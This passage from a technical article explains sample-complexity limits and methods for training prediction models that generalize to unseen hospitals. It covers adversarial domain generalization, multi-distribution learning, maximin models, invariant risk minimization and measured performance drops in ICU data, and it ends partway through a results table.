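The algorithm that Dwork, Hu and Shao analyse estimates every rule's error at each source and picks the rule whose highest error is lowest. With accurate estimates and $K$ randomly chosen hospitals, the share of hospitals where the chosen rule's error exceeds $\beta$ is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of order

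$$\frac{G\ln^2K+\ln(1/\delta)}{K}.$$

Their lower bound is of order $(G+\ln(1/\delta))/K$, even for an algorithm that knows each source's distribution exactly. If $G$ is 10 and the network accepts failure at 5 per cent of hospitals, it needs about 200 training hospitals, ignoring constants and logarithms. The constant in the lower bound is small, so only 13 are provably necessary.

The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which most hospitals provide no useful information, because every rule in the class is perfect there. The other hospitals make up a share $4\zeta$ of the population and are divided equally among $G$ types. Each type comes in two versions, and no model is acceptable at both. An algorithm has to guess the version of any type that is missing from its training hospitals. To keep the share of failures below $\zeta$, it needs training hospitals from about half of the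 types. This requires on the order of $G/\zeta$ training hospitals, because the informative ones are rare.

The upper and lower bounds cover slightly different tasks. The lower bound requires a few additional hospitals in the population, which supply the second version of each type. It also sets a stricter limit on the model's error. With $\alpha$ at 5 per cent and $\beta$ at 10 per cent, the lower bound applies to models with an error below about 5.3 per cent, whereas the algorithm guarantees only an error of at most 10 per cent. A network that accepts a 10 per cent error might therefore need fewer hospitals than the lower bound.

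A network will also rarely know $G$, which Dwork, Hu and Shao expect to be as hard to compute as the VC dimension usually is. The general upper limit on $G$ in terms of $d$ is too high to help. For $d=100$ and the same error limits, it is about 300, which requires 6,000 hospitals if the model may fail at 5 per cent of them. A network of 200 hospitals can rely on this theory only if its hospitals are similar enough to keep $G$ near 10.

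### When the next hospital may be anything

Hospitals that share data are rarely a random sample. Large research centres supply most of the records, and a remote clinic may differ from all of them. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu therefore let an adversary choose both the source hospitals and the target hospital, and call the task adversarial domain generalization.

No algorithm can guarantee a low error in this setting, because two rules can match on every source patient and still differ on every target patient. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu instead define a goal that depends on how much can be learned from the sources.

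They assume that the class contains a universal predictor, a rule whose error is at most $\alpha$ at every source. It need not be the best rule at any hospital, and it may do badly at the target. The benchmark set $H_\beta$ contains every rule whose error is at most $\beta$ at every source, where $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. These are the rules that survive testing at the sources. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained model $\hat h$ must satisfy

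$$R_Q(\hat h)\;\le\;\max_{f\in H_\beta}R_Q(f)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every target } Q.$$

The model therefore has to do about as well as the worst survivor, wherever it is used. Comparing it with the best survivor would be unreasonable, because even someone who knew the sources exactly could not tell which survivor is best.

For the hardest classes of VC dimension $d$, the total number of source records required is of order

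$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;K\,\big(d+\ln(1/\delta)\big),$$

and an algorithm achieves this up to logarithms. The lower bound applies when $d$ is at least $10\ln K$, which is 39 for 50 hospitals.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also consider relaxing the benchmark set to include rules whose error exceeds $\beta$ at up to a fraction $\gamma$ of the sources. The factor $K$ then becomes $1/\gamma$, for $\gamma$ between $1/K$ and $1/4$. The table gives the number of records for $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.10$ and $d=100$, ignoring constants and the term for $\delta$.

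| Where a surviving rule must do well | 50 hospitals | 500 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Every source | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| At least 90% of sources | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The distance between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matters as much as the number of hospitals. With 50 hospitals and the strict benchmark, lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 7.5 per cent triples the number of records needed to 600,000. If $\beta$ stays at 10 per cent and the universal predictor makes no errors at the sources, 50,000 records are enough.

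### Rules that fail at a single hospital

The lower bound comes from a class of rules in which each bad rule has a high error at only one hospital. Every patient's record is a long list of yes/no entries, and each rule predicts the value of one entry. One rule, the universal predictor, errs on 5 per cent of patients at each of the 50 hospitals. The other rules form 50 equal groups, one for each hospital. The rules in a hospital's group err on slightly more than 10 per cent of that hospital's patients and on 5 per cent of patients at every other hospital, so only the universal predictor has an error of at most 10 per cent at every hospital.

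At the target hospital, the entries are random and the outcome always equals the universal predictor's entry, so the universal predictor makes no errors and every other rule is wrong half the time. A model with a target error below 25 per cent therefore agrees with the universal predictor more often than with any other rule. Anyone who has such a model can use it to identify the universal predictor, so training the model is at least as hard as finding the predictor, even if the model is not in the class.

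If the algorithm is given the members of every group except one hospital's, 49 in all, the remaining candidates are the universal predictor and the rules in that hospital's group. They all have the same error rate at every other source, so only this hospital's records can help to tell them apart. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu call this a hidden-coordinate problem, in which the algorithm has to find the one entry that is wrong 5 per cent of the time among entries that are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

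Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the number of records. A class with VC dimension 100 can contain about $2^{100}$ rules of this kind, which leaves $2^{100}/50$ candidates, with a natural logarithm of about 65. To find the right one with probability 75 per cent, the algorithm needs at least about 49 nats of information. Each record provides at most 0.017 nats, the KL divergence between error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, so the hospital must supply at least about 2,900 records.

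The same argument applies to each of the 50 hospitals, which gives a total of about 145,000 records. This is close to the 200,000 in the table, so the constants are much less of a problem here than in most of the earlier bounds. The result also holds for an algorithm that decides after every record which hospital to sample next. A separate construction, in which the algorithm must choose between two rules, gives the $\ln(1/\delta)$ term.

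Under the relaxed benchmark with $\gamma=0.1$, a rule may fail at five of the 50 sources. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu obtain a lower bound by making copies of hospitals. Fifty hospitals can form eight groups of at least six identical hospitals, and a rule that fails in one group fails at six or more hospitals, more than the five allowed. The problem is then as hard as the strict one with eight hospitals, which takes about 24,000 records by the same calculation.

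### Two ways to find a survivor

Any rule in the benchmark set meets the goal at every target, since it cannot do worse than the worst rule in the set. The algorithms therefore only have to find one rule whose measured error is no higher than the midpoint of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which is 7.5 per cent in the example. They reject rules with a higher measured error.

The subset-certificate learner tests every rule on every set of hospitals large enough to disqualify it, which means 50 single hospitals under the strict benchmark and 15.9 million possible sets of six under the relaxed one. A rule that fails at six hospitals has an average error above 10 per cent on the set of those six, while the universal predictor's average error is at most 5 per cent on every set. Because the sets share records, the number of tests affects the sample size only through its logarithm, which is about 17 and small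 compared with $d=100$.

With 5,000 hospitals, a disqualifying set has 501 members, and the logarithm of the number of sets rises to about 1,600. The random-domain batch learner avoids this growth with the number of hospitals. It repeatedly picks a hospital at random and draws a small batch of records from it. The batch counts as bad for any rule whose error on it is above 7.5 per cent. After enough rounds, the learner returns the rule with the fewest bad batches. The universal predictor rarely has a bad batch, while a disqualified rule has them at more than a tenth of the hospitals. When there are many hospitals, the learner doesn't need records from most of them.

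Both algorithms compare all the rules in the class, and the theory does not account for the computing time this takes. Checking each rule in turn is infeasible for a class with $2^{100}$ rules.

### A model for the observed hospitals only

A model needs far fewer records if it only has to work at the hospitals that supply them. Multi-distribution learning seeks a model whose highest error across the $K$ hospitals is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest such error that any single rule in the class can achieve. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) posed the optimal number of records as an open problem. At the time, the known lower bound was of order $(d+K)/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors, and the best guarantees required more records than that.

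*Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently came close to the same rate. With $d=100$, $K=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that rate gives 60,000 records, compared with 2 million for learning separately at every hospital.

In each round, the algorithm by Zhang and colleagues trains a rule on a weighted mixture of hospitals, then raises the weights of those where the rule did badly. As a hospital's weight grows, the algorithm draws more records from it and reuses the earlier ones. The final model picks one of the trained rules at random for each patient. Zhang and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that has to return a single rule from the class needs more records, on the order of $dK/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst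 case.

That restriction does not explain the factor $Kd$ for unseen hospitals, because the bound in *Rural Readiness* allows any kind of model. The hidden-coordinate example does explain the factor. In that example, a model can pick one of the class's rules at random for each patient, without training on any records. At any source, only one rule in 50 errs on 10 per cent of patients and the rest err on 5 per cent, so the model's error is about 5.1 per cent. The model is therefore nearly as good as the universal predictor at every observed hospital, but it is wrong half the time at the target.

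The number of records needed for unseen hospitals also falls to order $K+d$ if $\beta$ is more than $2\alpha$ and the class contains the majority vote of any collection of its rules. A majority vote is wrong only when at least half of its members are, so its error is at most twice their average error. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu use this to turn the randomised model into a rule that survives at every source. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.15$ and 500 hospitals, the number of records needed drops from 750,000 to 240,000, ignoring constants. But adding majority votes to a class may also add survivors that do badly at the target, which would weaken the guarantee.

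Noise in the outcomes can raise the cost even for observed hospitals. If one rule makes no errors anywhere, order $(d+K)/\varepsilon$ records are enough, or 3,000 in the example. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, consider a rule that is best at every hospital but is contradicted by each patient's outcome with probability one quarter. At a single hospital, this noise changes the requirement only by a constant factor. With $K$ hospitals, every algorithm needs at least order

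$$\frac d\varepsilon+K\min\!\left(\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\,\frac d\varepsilon\right)$$

records, or about 22,000 in the example, even if it may give each hospital its own model. The extra cost comes from checking the model. To find out whether its error at a hospital is 25 or 30 per cent takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ records, and the algorithm cannot skip a hospital, because the model may fail at any of them. If the noise may differ between hospitals and the algorithm must match the unknown lowest error at each, the lower bound gains a term of order $K\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, another 10,000 records.

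### Labelled records from the new hospital

In the worst case, labelled records from the target hospital do not lower the order of the amount of source data required until there are about $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ of them, which is enough to train a model on those records alone. For $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is about 40,000 records, ignoring constants and the term for $\delta$.

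To prove this, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu make the outcomes at the target noisy, so that even the universal predictor is right only somewhat more than half the time. Each local record then provides information of order $\varepsilon^2$ about which rule is universal. Solving the hidden-coordinate problem at each source requires information of order $d$. If the local records provide only a small part of this, each of the 50 hospitals still has to provide the rest.

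The result gives only orders of magnitude, but the constants matter to a hospital deciding whether to collect labels. With the noise set as high as the argument allows, each local record supplies information of 0.02, so reaching the required 49 would take about 2,400 labels. The proof therefore shows that source records remain necessary up to about 2,400 local labels, not 40,000. It also allows the number of source records required to fall gradually before that point, perhaps to half at 1,200 labels.

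If the surviving rules make no errors at the target, the threshold is of order $d/\varepsilon$, or 2,000 labels in the example, because the algorithm can reject a wrong rule the first time its prediction differs from a local outcome. A hospital that shares more structure with the sources may need far fewer labels, as in the earlier examples with a few shared combinations of features.

### What a guarantee relative to the worst survivor is worth

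The guarantee is useful when testing at the source hospitals eliminates every rule that would do badly at the target. If all the remaining rules have an error of at most 12 per cent at a remote clinic, the model's error there is at most 12 per cent plus $\varepsilon$. But if one of them is wrong about half of the clinic's patients, the model could also be wrong about half of them without violating the guarantee. The clinic needs outcome data from its own patients to tell which case applies.

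The guarantee also does not depend on how well an algorithm chooses among the rules that pass at every source hospital. It is the same for a rule based on a known disease mechanism as for one based on a local billing code. Medical knowledge that excludes the billing-code rule would improve the guarantee without any additional records, and so would the invariance assumptions of the next section.

Relaxing the benchmark reduces the number of records needed but can weaken the guarantee. Suppose 45 of the 50 sources are city hospitals and five are rural. Setting $\gamma=0.1$ saves the network 160,000 records, but a rule that fails at all five rural hospitals still counts as a survivor. The algorithm may return that rule even though the rural hospitals are the sources most like the clinic the network wanted to help. The relaxation is safer when the failures it permits come from corrupted or unusual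 data than when they come from a recognisable kind of hospital.

The lower bound does not have this weakness. It applies even when the universal predictor makes no errors at the target and is the only survivor, so the benchmark is the strictest possible. A network with too few records may therefore release a model that is wrong about a quarter of the patients at a hospital where a perfect rule exists. This is a worst case because every bad rule fails at only one source hospital. If bad rules tend to fail at many hospitals, far fewer records would be enough to detect them.

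The relaxed guarantee is easier to interpret if the source hospitals are a random sample. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that, with enough hospitals, every surviving rule then has an error within a slightly higher limit at all but a fraction of about $\gamma$ of new hospitals. To limit failures to 5 per cent, a network can set $\gamma$ to about 0.05. If $G$ is 10, it needs on the order of 200 hospitals and 400 records from each, or 80,000 in total. Estimating every rule's error at each hospital to within 5 percentage points, as in the analysis by Dwork, Hu and Shao, would take about 40,000 records from each, or 8 million in total.

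## Which assumptions about hospitals lower the limits?

The guarantees for unseen hospitals were weak because nothing connected the new hospital to the old ones. An analyst can strengthen them by assuming that the new hospital's data distribution is a mixture of the training hospitals' distributions, or that some causal mechanism works the same way at every hospital even though the hospitals differ in other respects. Either assumption rules out some of the cases a proof could use to build a lower bound.

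### A mixture of the training hospitals

Suppose 30 per cent of a new hospital's patients are like those of hospital A and 70 per cent are like those of hospital B. A model that misclassifies 10 per cent of patients at A and 20 per cent at B will misclassify 17 per cent at the new hospital. The error at a mixture is always a weighted average of the errors at the source hospitals, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) point out in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that minimising the worst error over all mixtures is therefore the same problem as minimising the worst error over the training hospitals. Multi-distribution learning thus covers every mixture without needing extra records.

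In this version, patients and outcomes mix together. Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, lets the new health centre have any patient mix and applies the assumption only to the distribution of $Y$ given $X$:

$$Q(Y\mid X)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\,P_k(Y\mid X),\qquad q_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k q_k=1.$$

The target hospital has measurements but no outcomes, so the data show its patient mix but not the weights $q_k$. Guo looks for the linear model, called the maximin model, that has the highest explained variance under the least favourable weights. For outcomes centred on zero, the explained variance is $\mathbb{E}_Q[Y^2-(Y-f(X))^2]$.

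Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) extend this to other kinds of model in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They prove that the maximin model is a weighted average of the source hospitals' models. The weights minimise the mean square of the combined predictions for the target hospital's patients. A standard optimiser can find them, and hospitals need to share only their fitted models.

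For example, two uncorrelated features with standard deviation 1 might predict length of stay, with coefficients of 2 and 1 at hospital A and 2 and −3 at hospital B. Pooling equal numbers of records from similar patients at the two hospitals gives coefficients of 2 and −1.

| Model | Coefficients | Variance explained if the target is like A | Variance explained if the target is like B |
|---|---|---|---|
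| Pooled | 2, −1 | 1 | 9 |
| Maximin | 2, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The matching hospital's own model | as above | 5 | 13 |

The maximin model drops the second feature because its effect changes sign. Guo notes that the maximin model generally keeps effects with the same sign at every source and shrinks the others. It guarantees a value of 4, and no algorithm can guarantee more. If the target is three-quarters A and one-quarter B, its true coefficients are exactly 2 and 0, and no model can explain more than 4 there.

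Medical knowledge about the weights can raise this limit. Assuming the target is at least half like B raises the best guarantee to 5, with coefficients 2 and −1. If that assumption is wrong and the target is like A, the same model explains only 1. Wang and colleagues recommend allowing every mixture when prior knowledge is limited. They don't minimise the worst squared error because the weights would then depend on how noisy the outcomes are at each hospital, as well as on how the hospitals' models differ.

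The maximin model has no guarantee if the target hospital is not a mixture of the training hospitals. Suppose the new hospital moves long-stay patients to a rehabilitation unit, which lowers the first coefficient to 0.5. The model's explained variance is then −2, which is worse than predicting the average stay for everyone. The analyst could not detect this from records without outcomes.

Letting the weights be slightly negative, while still summing to 1, extends the set. If a model's errors at three hospitals are 10, 12 and 20 per cent and no weight may fall below −0.2, its worst error rises from 20 to 23.6 per cent. The extended set covers only hospitals that differ from the sources in the ways the sources differ from one another. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that optimising over such extrapolations is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. They also study a game in which the model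 is updated after each new hospital and the aim is to keep its total error close to that of the best fixed model. In that game, pooled training, or a version with added noise, achieves the best possible rate for both mixtures and extrapolations.

### A mechanism that is the same everywhere

A disease may raise a lab value through the same biology at every hospital, while its link to scan brightness depends on local practice. A model that uses only features whose link to the disease is the same everywhere, called an invariant predictor, keeps working when local practice changes. It is hard to find out which features these are.

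Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and co-workers introduced in 2019, tries to learn this from the differences between hospitals. It looks for a transformation $\Phi$ of the records on which one classifier $c$ is the best choice at every source:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,c}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_{P_k}(c\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that } c \text{ minimises } R_{P_k}(\,\cdot\,\circ\Phi)\text{ for every }k.$$

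Brightness fails this test if the best predictor gives it more weight at one hospital than at another. Unlike the representation matching discussed earlier, IRM does not require the features to have the same distribution at every hospital.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) examined whether the test is strict enough in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the stable features have the same normal distribution, given the outcome, at every hospital. There are also $d_s$ spurious features, whose averages in sick and healthy patients vary between hospitals. Each hospital supplies unlimited records. They prove that, for linear transformations and hospitals that differ in sufficiently varied ways, the solution of IRM is the best invariant predictor if and only if

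$$K>d_s.$$

With fewer hospitals, the solution uses spurious features, which give it a lower training error than the invariant predictor.

An example with two hospitals and two spurious features shows why. Suppose half of all patients are sick, and a lab value averages 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones at both hospitals. At hospital A, brightness averages 2 in the sick and −2 in the healthy, while contrast is unrelated to the disease. At hospital B, brightness and contrast swap roles. All three features have standard deviation 1 within each group. Neither brightness nor contrast passes the test alone, but their sum does, because it averages 2 in the sick and −2 in the healthy at both hospitals.

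A model that uses only the lab value misclassifies 16 per cent of patients, one that uses only the sum misclassifies 8 per cent, and one that uses both misclassifies 4 per cent, so IRM uses both. At a new hospital where the sum's link to the disease is reversed, the model that uses both misclassifies 72 per cent of patients, while the one that uses only the lab value still misclassifies 16 per cent. A third training hospital would normally rule out the sum, because each hospital adds an equation that a spurious combination must satisfy. For an image with 1,000 spurious features, IRM needs more than 1,000 training hospitals.

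In this small example, no other algorithm can identify the stable feature either. The same records would also fit if the sum were stable and the lab value spurious. If the new hospital reverses whichever is spurious, its patients look the same in both cases but have opposite outcomes, as in the example with interleaved lab values. An analyst who knows from medicine that the lab value is the stable feature avoids the problem without extra data.

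Other differences between hospitals can also identify the spurious features. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, assume that the variances and correlations of these features change randomly from one hospital to the next. Their algorithm takes a few hospitals, keeps the combinations of features that behave alike in patients with the same outcome, and repeats the process with new hospitals. The number of hospitals it needs grows only logarithmically with $d_s$, whereas pooled training and IRM can fail on the same problems with as many as $d_s$ hospitals. A better algorithm can therefore avoid the requirement $K>d_s$ when hospitals differ in this way.

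Even a large number of hospitals may not be enough for IRM when the model can learn nonlinear transformations, as a neural network can. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features for patients like those in the training data and adds spurious features for everyone else. With 1,000 spurious features, it can match the invariant predictor on all but one in 37 trillion training patients, so the penalty that IRM uses in practice is nearly the same for both. At a hospital whose spurious features lie far enough from those seen in training, it behaves like the pooled model for almost every patient. If the spurious links are also strongly reversed there, it is wrong about nearly all patients.

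### When the training hospitals reveal part of the mechanism

Most networks fall somewhere between learning the whole mechanism and learning nothing about it. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) treat this general case in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. In their linear model, a patient at hospital $k$ has

$$X=A_k+\eta,\qquad Y=w^{*\top}X+\xi.$$

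The shift $A_k$ differs between hospitals, and one training hospital, the reference, has no shift. The mechanism $w^*$ and the distribution of the noise $(\eta,\xi)$ are the same at every hospital. The two noise terms may be correlated, for instance because an unrecorded illness affects both the measurements and the outcome. If they are, ordinary regression does not recover $w^*$.

Let $\theta$ stand for the coefficients and the noise covariance together. Two values of $\theta$ are observationally equivalent if they produce the same means and covariances of $X$ and $Y$ at every training hospital. More records from those hospitals could never tell them apart. Let $\Theta_{\text{eq}}$ be the set of values equivalent to the truth, and let $\mathcal{Q}(\theta)$ be the set of target hospitals that the permitted shifts can produce under $\theta$. The worst-case robust risk of a model $h$ is

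$$\sup_{\theta\in\Theta_{\text{eq}}}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}(\theta)}R_Q(h).$$

The smallest worst-case error that any model can achieve over the possible target hospitals is a lower bound on the error that any method can guarantee. In the minimax formula at the start, an adversary also chose the source hospitals. Here the source hospitals are fixed, so the bound applies to the analyst's actual network.

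Comparing the training hospitals reveals $w^*$ only along seen directions, those in which the average or the spread of the features differed between them. Let $w_S$ be the revealed part of $w^*$ and $C$ the greatest possible length of the rest. The target's shift may have a mean square of up to $u$ in certain unseen directions, and it may reach $a$ times a known matrix $M$ in the seen ones. For a linear model with coefficients $w$, Kostin and colleagues prove that the worst-case robust risk equals

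$$u\,(C+\|w_U\|)^2+a\,(w_S-w)^\top M\,(w_S-w)+R_0(w),$$

where $w_U$ is the part of $w$ in the unseen directions and $R_0$ is the risk at the reference hospital. Every linear model therefore has a worst-case robust risk of at least

$$u\,C^2+\min_{w}\left[a\,(w_S-w)^\top M\,(w_S-w)+R_0(w)\right].$$

When $u$ is above a certain threshold, the exact limit has the same form, but the minimum is taken only over models that ignore the unseen directions. The limit levels off as shifts in seen directions grow, because a model can use $w_S$, but it keeps rising in proportion to $u$ as shifts in unseen directions grow.

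### A lab value and a scanner setting

Suppose a model predicts a radiologist's severity score from a lab value and the scanner's exposure setting. The average lab value varied across the training hospitals. The exposure setting varied from patient to patient, but its average was the same at every hospital. At the reference hospital, both features have standard deviation 1 and are uncorrelated. Regression there gives coefficients of 1.5 for the lab value and 0.8 for the setting, with a residual variance of 1.

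Across hospitals, the average score rises by 1 for each unit of the average lab value. The mechanism's coefficient for the lab value is therefore 1, and the other 0.5 comes from something unrecorded. The analyst can't make this comparison for the exposure setting. A higher exposure might make the disease look worse, or technicians might raise the exposure for sicker patients. The analyst assumes only that its true coefficient lies between −1 and 1, so $C=1$.

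Let the target's lab values shift by up to 2 standard deviations ($a=4$). The formula then gives these worst-case squared errors for different shifts in the scanner setting, also in standard deviations:

| Model | No shift | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression at the reference hospital | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 15.0 |
| Adjusted for shifts in the lab value only | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 14.2 |
| Best linear model | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

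The adjustment lowers the lab value's coefficient from 1.5 to 1.1. If the lab values could shift without limit, the entry of 1.2 would rise only to 1.25. Shifts in the setting can increase the error much more. If the model gives the setting a coefficient of 0.8 and the true coefficient is −1, each unit of shift adds 1.8 to the gap between prediction and outcome. The best model reduces the coefficient to 0.44 for a shift of 0.5 and to zero for shifts of about 0.9 or more. Ignoring the setting protects against these shifts but adds 0.64 to the squared error at the training hospitals.

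Unlabelled records from the target would show how far its settings have moved, but not whether a higher setting raises or lowers the score. Adding a training hospital with a different average setting would reveal the setting's coefficient. If hospitals differ only in their averages, each added hospital reveals at most one new direction, so learning the whole mechanism takes at least as many additional hospitals as there are features. Fewer are enough if the target shifts only in directions already seen among the training hospitals.

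### Gene-expression experiments

Kostin and colleagues tested these ideas on measurements of 622 genes in 162,751 cells. The shifts came from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. They chose 28 genes that were always active and predicted the activity of each from the three genes most strongly related to it. For training, they used 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been suppressed. In the test data, 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of the cells came from experiments on the other two predictor genes, which gave 12 combinations of training and test data for each predicted gene.

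When the test data contained no new kind of shift, the best methods were anchor regression, which guards against shifts in directions seen during training, and a related method called DRIG. With any share of unseen shifts, both did worse than ordinary regression. The predictor that minimises the worst-case robust risk did better than all three, and its advantage grew with that share. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the older invariance methods rose considerably.

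Correlation between features may explain why anchor regression fell behind ordinary regression. A method that reduces the weight on one gene can move that weight to a correlated gene whose shifts were absent from the training data. The experiments are a good match for the theory because every test shift acted directly on one of the model's inputs. The linear model assumes that the mechanism for $Y$ stays fixed, so it would not hold at a hospital that changes how doctors define or record the outcome.

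Gains from anchor regression in medicine have been modest so far. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) used a version based on decision trees to predict creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. Squared error fell by around 1 per cent on four intensive-care data sets new to the model and by around 3 per cent at a children's unit. The paper describes these improvements as substantial for this task.

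### Pooled training against specialised methods

Outside medicine, large benchmarks have compared pooled training with methods designed for unseen domains. DomainBed, the best known, trains a model on several sources of images, such as photographs and sketches, and tests it on another. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tuned pooled training more thoroughly than before by training for longer, reusing the validation data, starting from better weights and averaging the weights during training. With one standard network, this raised average accuracy over five collections from 64.2 to 68.9 per cent. The best earlier method scored 68.1 per cent, and two methods that align features across sources scored 62.6 and 64.5 per cent. The best earlier method also owed its score largely to averaging weights and staying close to the pretrained network, neither of which assumes anything about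 how the domains are related.

Pretraining may account for much of the success on these benchmarks. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) sorted the test images by how well a pretrained model already matched them to their labels. After training on the source domains, accuracy was close to perfect on well-matched images and could be almost zero on badly matched ones, where recent methods did no better than older ones.

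Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks for *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, which covers tasks that combine inputs such as video, sound and text. The table gives average percentage accuracy with all available inputs.

| Task | Pooled training | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
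| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| Machine faults | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over pooling as marginal overall, although 8 points on machine faults is a large gain. The best method changes from task to task, which makes it hard for an analyst to choose one. One method that was among the best on kitchen videos came last on machine faults, slightly below pooling. The third column shows whichever method did best on each test, so it overstates what an analyst would gain by choosing a method in advance. The networks in the last column learned from the target's labels, so that column is not a theoretical limit.

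*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) suggests why pooling performs well. In most image benchmarks, one classifier is right for every domain, since a dog is a dog in a photograph and in a sketch. Knowing the domain then adds nothing, and training on pooled data targets the right classifier. The paper proves that when concept shift changes the best prediction from one hospital to another, a model without information about the hospital cannot do as well as the best model that has it.

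Suppose patients of a certain kind have an 80 per cent risk of readmission at half of all hospitals and a 30 per cent risk at the other half. The pooled risk is 55 per cent, so a pooled model predicts readmission at every hospital and is wrong for 45 per cent of these patients on average. A model that is also given the hospital's type is wrong for 25 per cent. The type could be inferred from a description of the hospital or from its unlabelled patient records, but if both types have the same description and treat the same mix of patients, the error stays at 45 per cent.

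## Do the limits show in hospital data?

Studies of hospital models rarely report the share of patients a model misclassifies. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a rule that flags nobody misclassifies only 2 per cent of all patients but is useless. Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains the AUROC as the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5.

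The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so doubling every patient's predicted risk doesn't change it. Pure label shift doesn't change a fixed model's AUROC either. The AUROC therefore doesn't measure some of the errors that the theorems cover. As a rough conversion, if half of the patients are ill and the scores of ill and healthy patients follow normal distributions with the same spread, a fall in AUROC from 0.79 to 0.72 raises the share of misclassified patients from about 28 to 34 per cent.

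### A measured drop and a proved limit

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues used 334,812 intensive-care stays from four databases: AmsterdamUMCdb from the Netherlands, HiRID from Switzerland, MIMIC-IV from Boston, and eICU, which covers 208 US hospitals. They trained neural networks on each database to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. On patients from the same database, the AUROC was 0.838 to 0.869 for death, 0.823 to 0.866 for acute kidney injury and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. On the other databases, the AUROC was up to 0.200 lower.

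Such a drop is not a lower bound on error, and it does not even measure what the move cost. The sepsis model from eICU scored 0.749 at home and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, so it seemed to improve. But a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 there. The measured drop therefore has two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.749-0.769}_{\text{measured drop: }-0.020}=\underbrace{(0.749-0.824)}_{\text{easier task: }-0.075}+\underbrace{(0.824-0.769)}_{\text{loss from transfer: }0.055}.$$

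Sepsis was easier to predict in the Boston data, which hid the loss from transfer. At a hospital whose mix of patients makes sepsis harder to predict, the AUROC could fall a long way with no loss from transfer. To measure the loss from transfer separately from the difference in difficulty, an analyst has to train a second model on the new hospital's records, with the same variables and equally careful tuning, and test both models on the same patients.

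Many published reports of a drop in performance lack this comparison. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 outside evaluations, covering more than 2.3 million patients, of prediction tools from Epic, a large supplier of health-record software. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the pooled estimate was 0.65. In one of the studies, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. These figures come without results for a locally trained sepsis model, so we can't tell how much better any model could have done at the hospital where the AUROC was 0.54.

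The loss from transfer is measured for one algorithm, and another might lose less with the same source records, so it is not a lower bound. The locally trained model doesn't necessarily show the best possible performance either, since it may have had too few records. A lower bound covers every algorithm, but only for the worst problem in a stated set, so no test on one pair of hospitals can confirm or refute it. Measurements can show whether ordinary hospitals behave like the hard cases in the proofs.

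### Local models tested on the same patients

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) makes the full comparison for two neural networks developed on MIMIC-IV. One predicts death in intensive care and the other discharge within 48 hours, both from 16 routine variables. The outside test sets contained 1,653 stays from Amsterdam, 15,567 from eICU and 1,830 from HiRID. The table gives the AUROC of each version.

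| Outcome and database | Original model | Trained only on local records | Original, retrained locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.963 | 0.974 |
| Death, eICU | 0.834 | about 0.95 | 0.955 |
| Death, HiRID | 0.868 | about 0.97 | 0.986 |
| Discharge, Amsterdam | 0.651 | 0.823 | 0.815 |
| Discharge, eICU | 0.552 | 0.716 | 0.698 |
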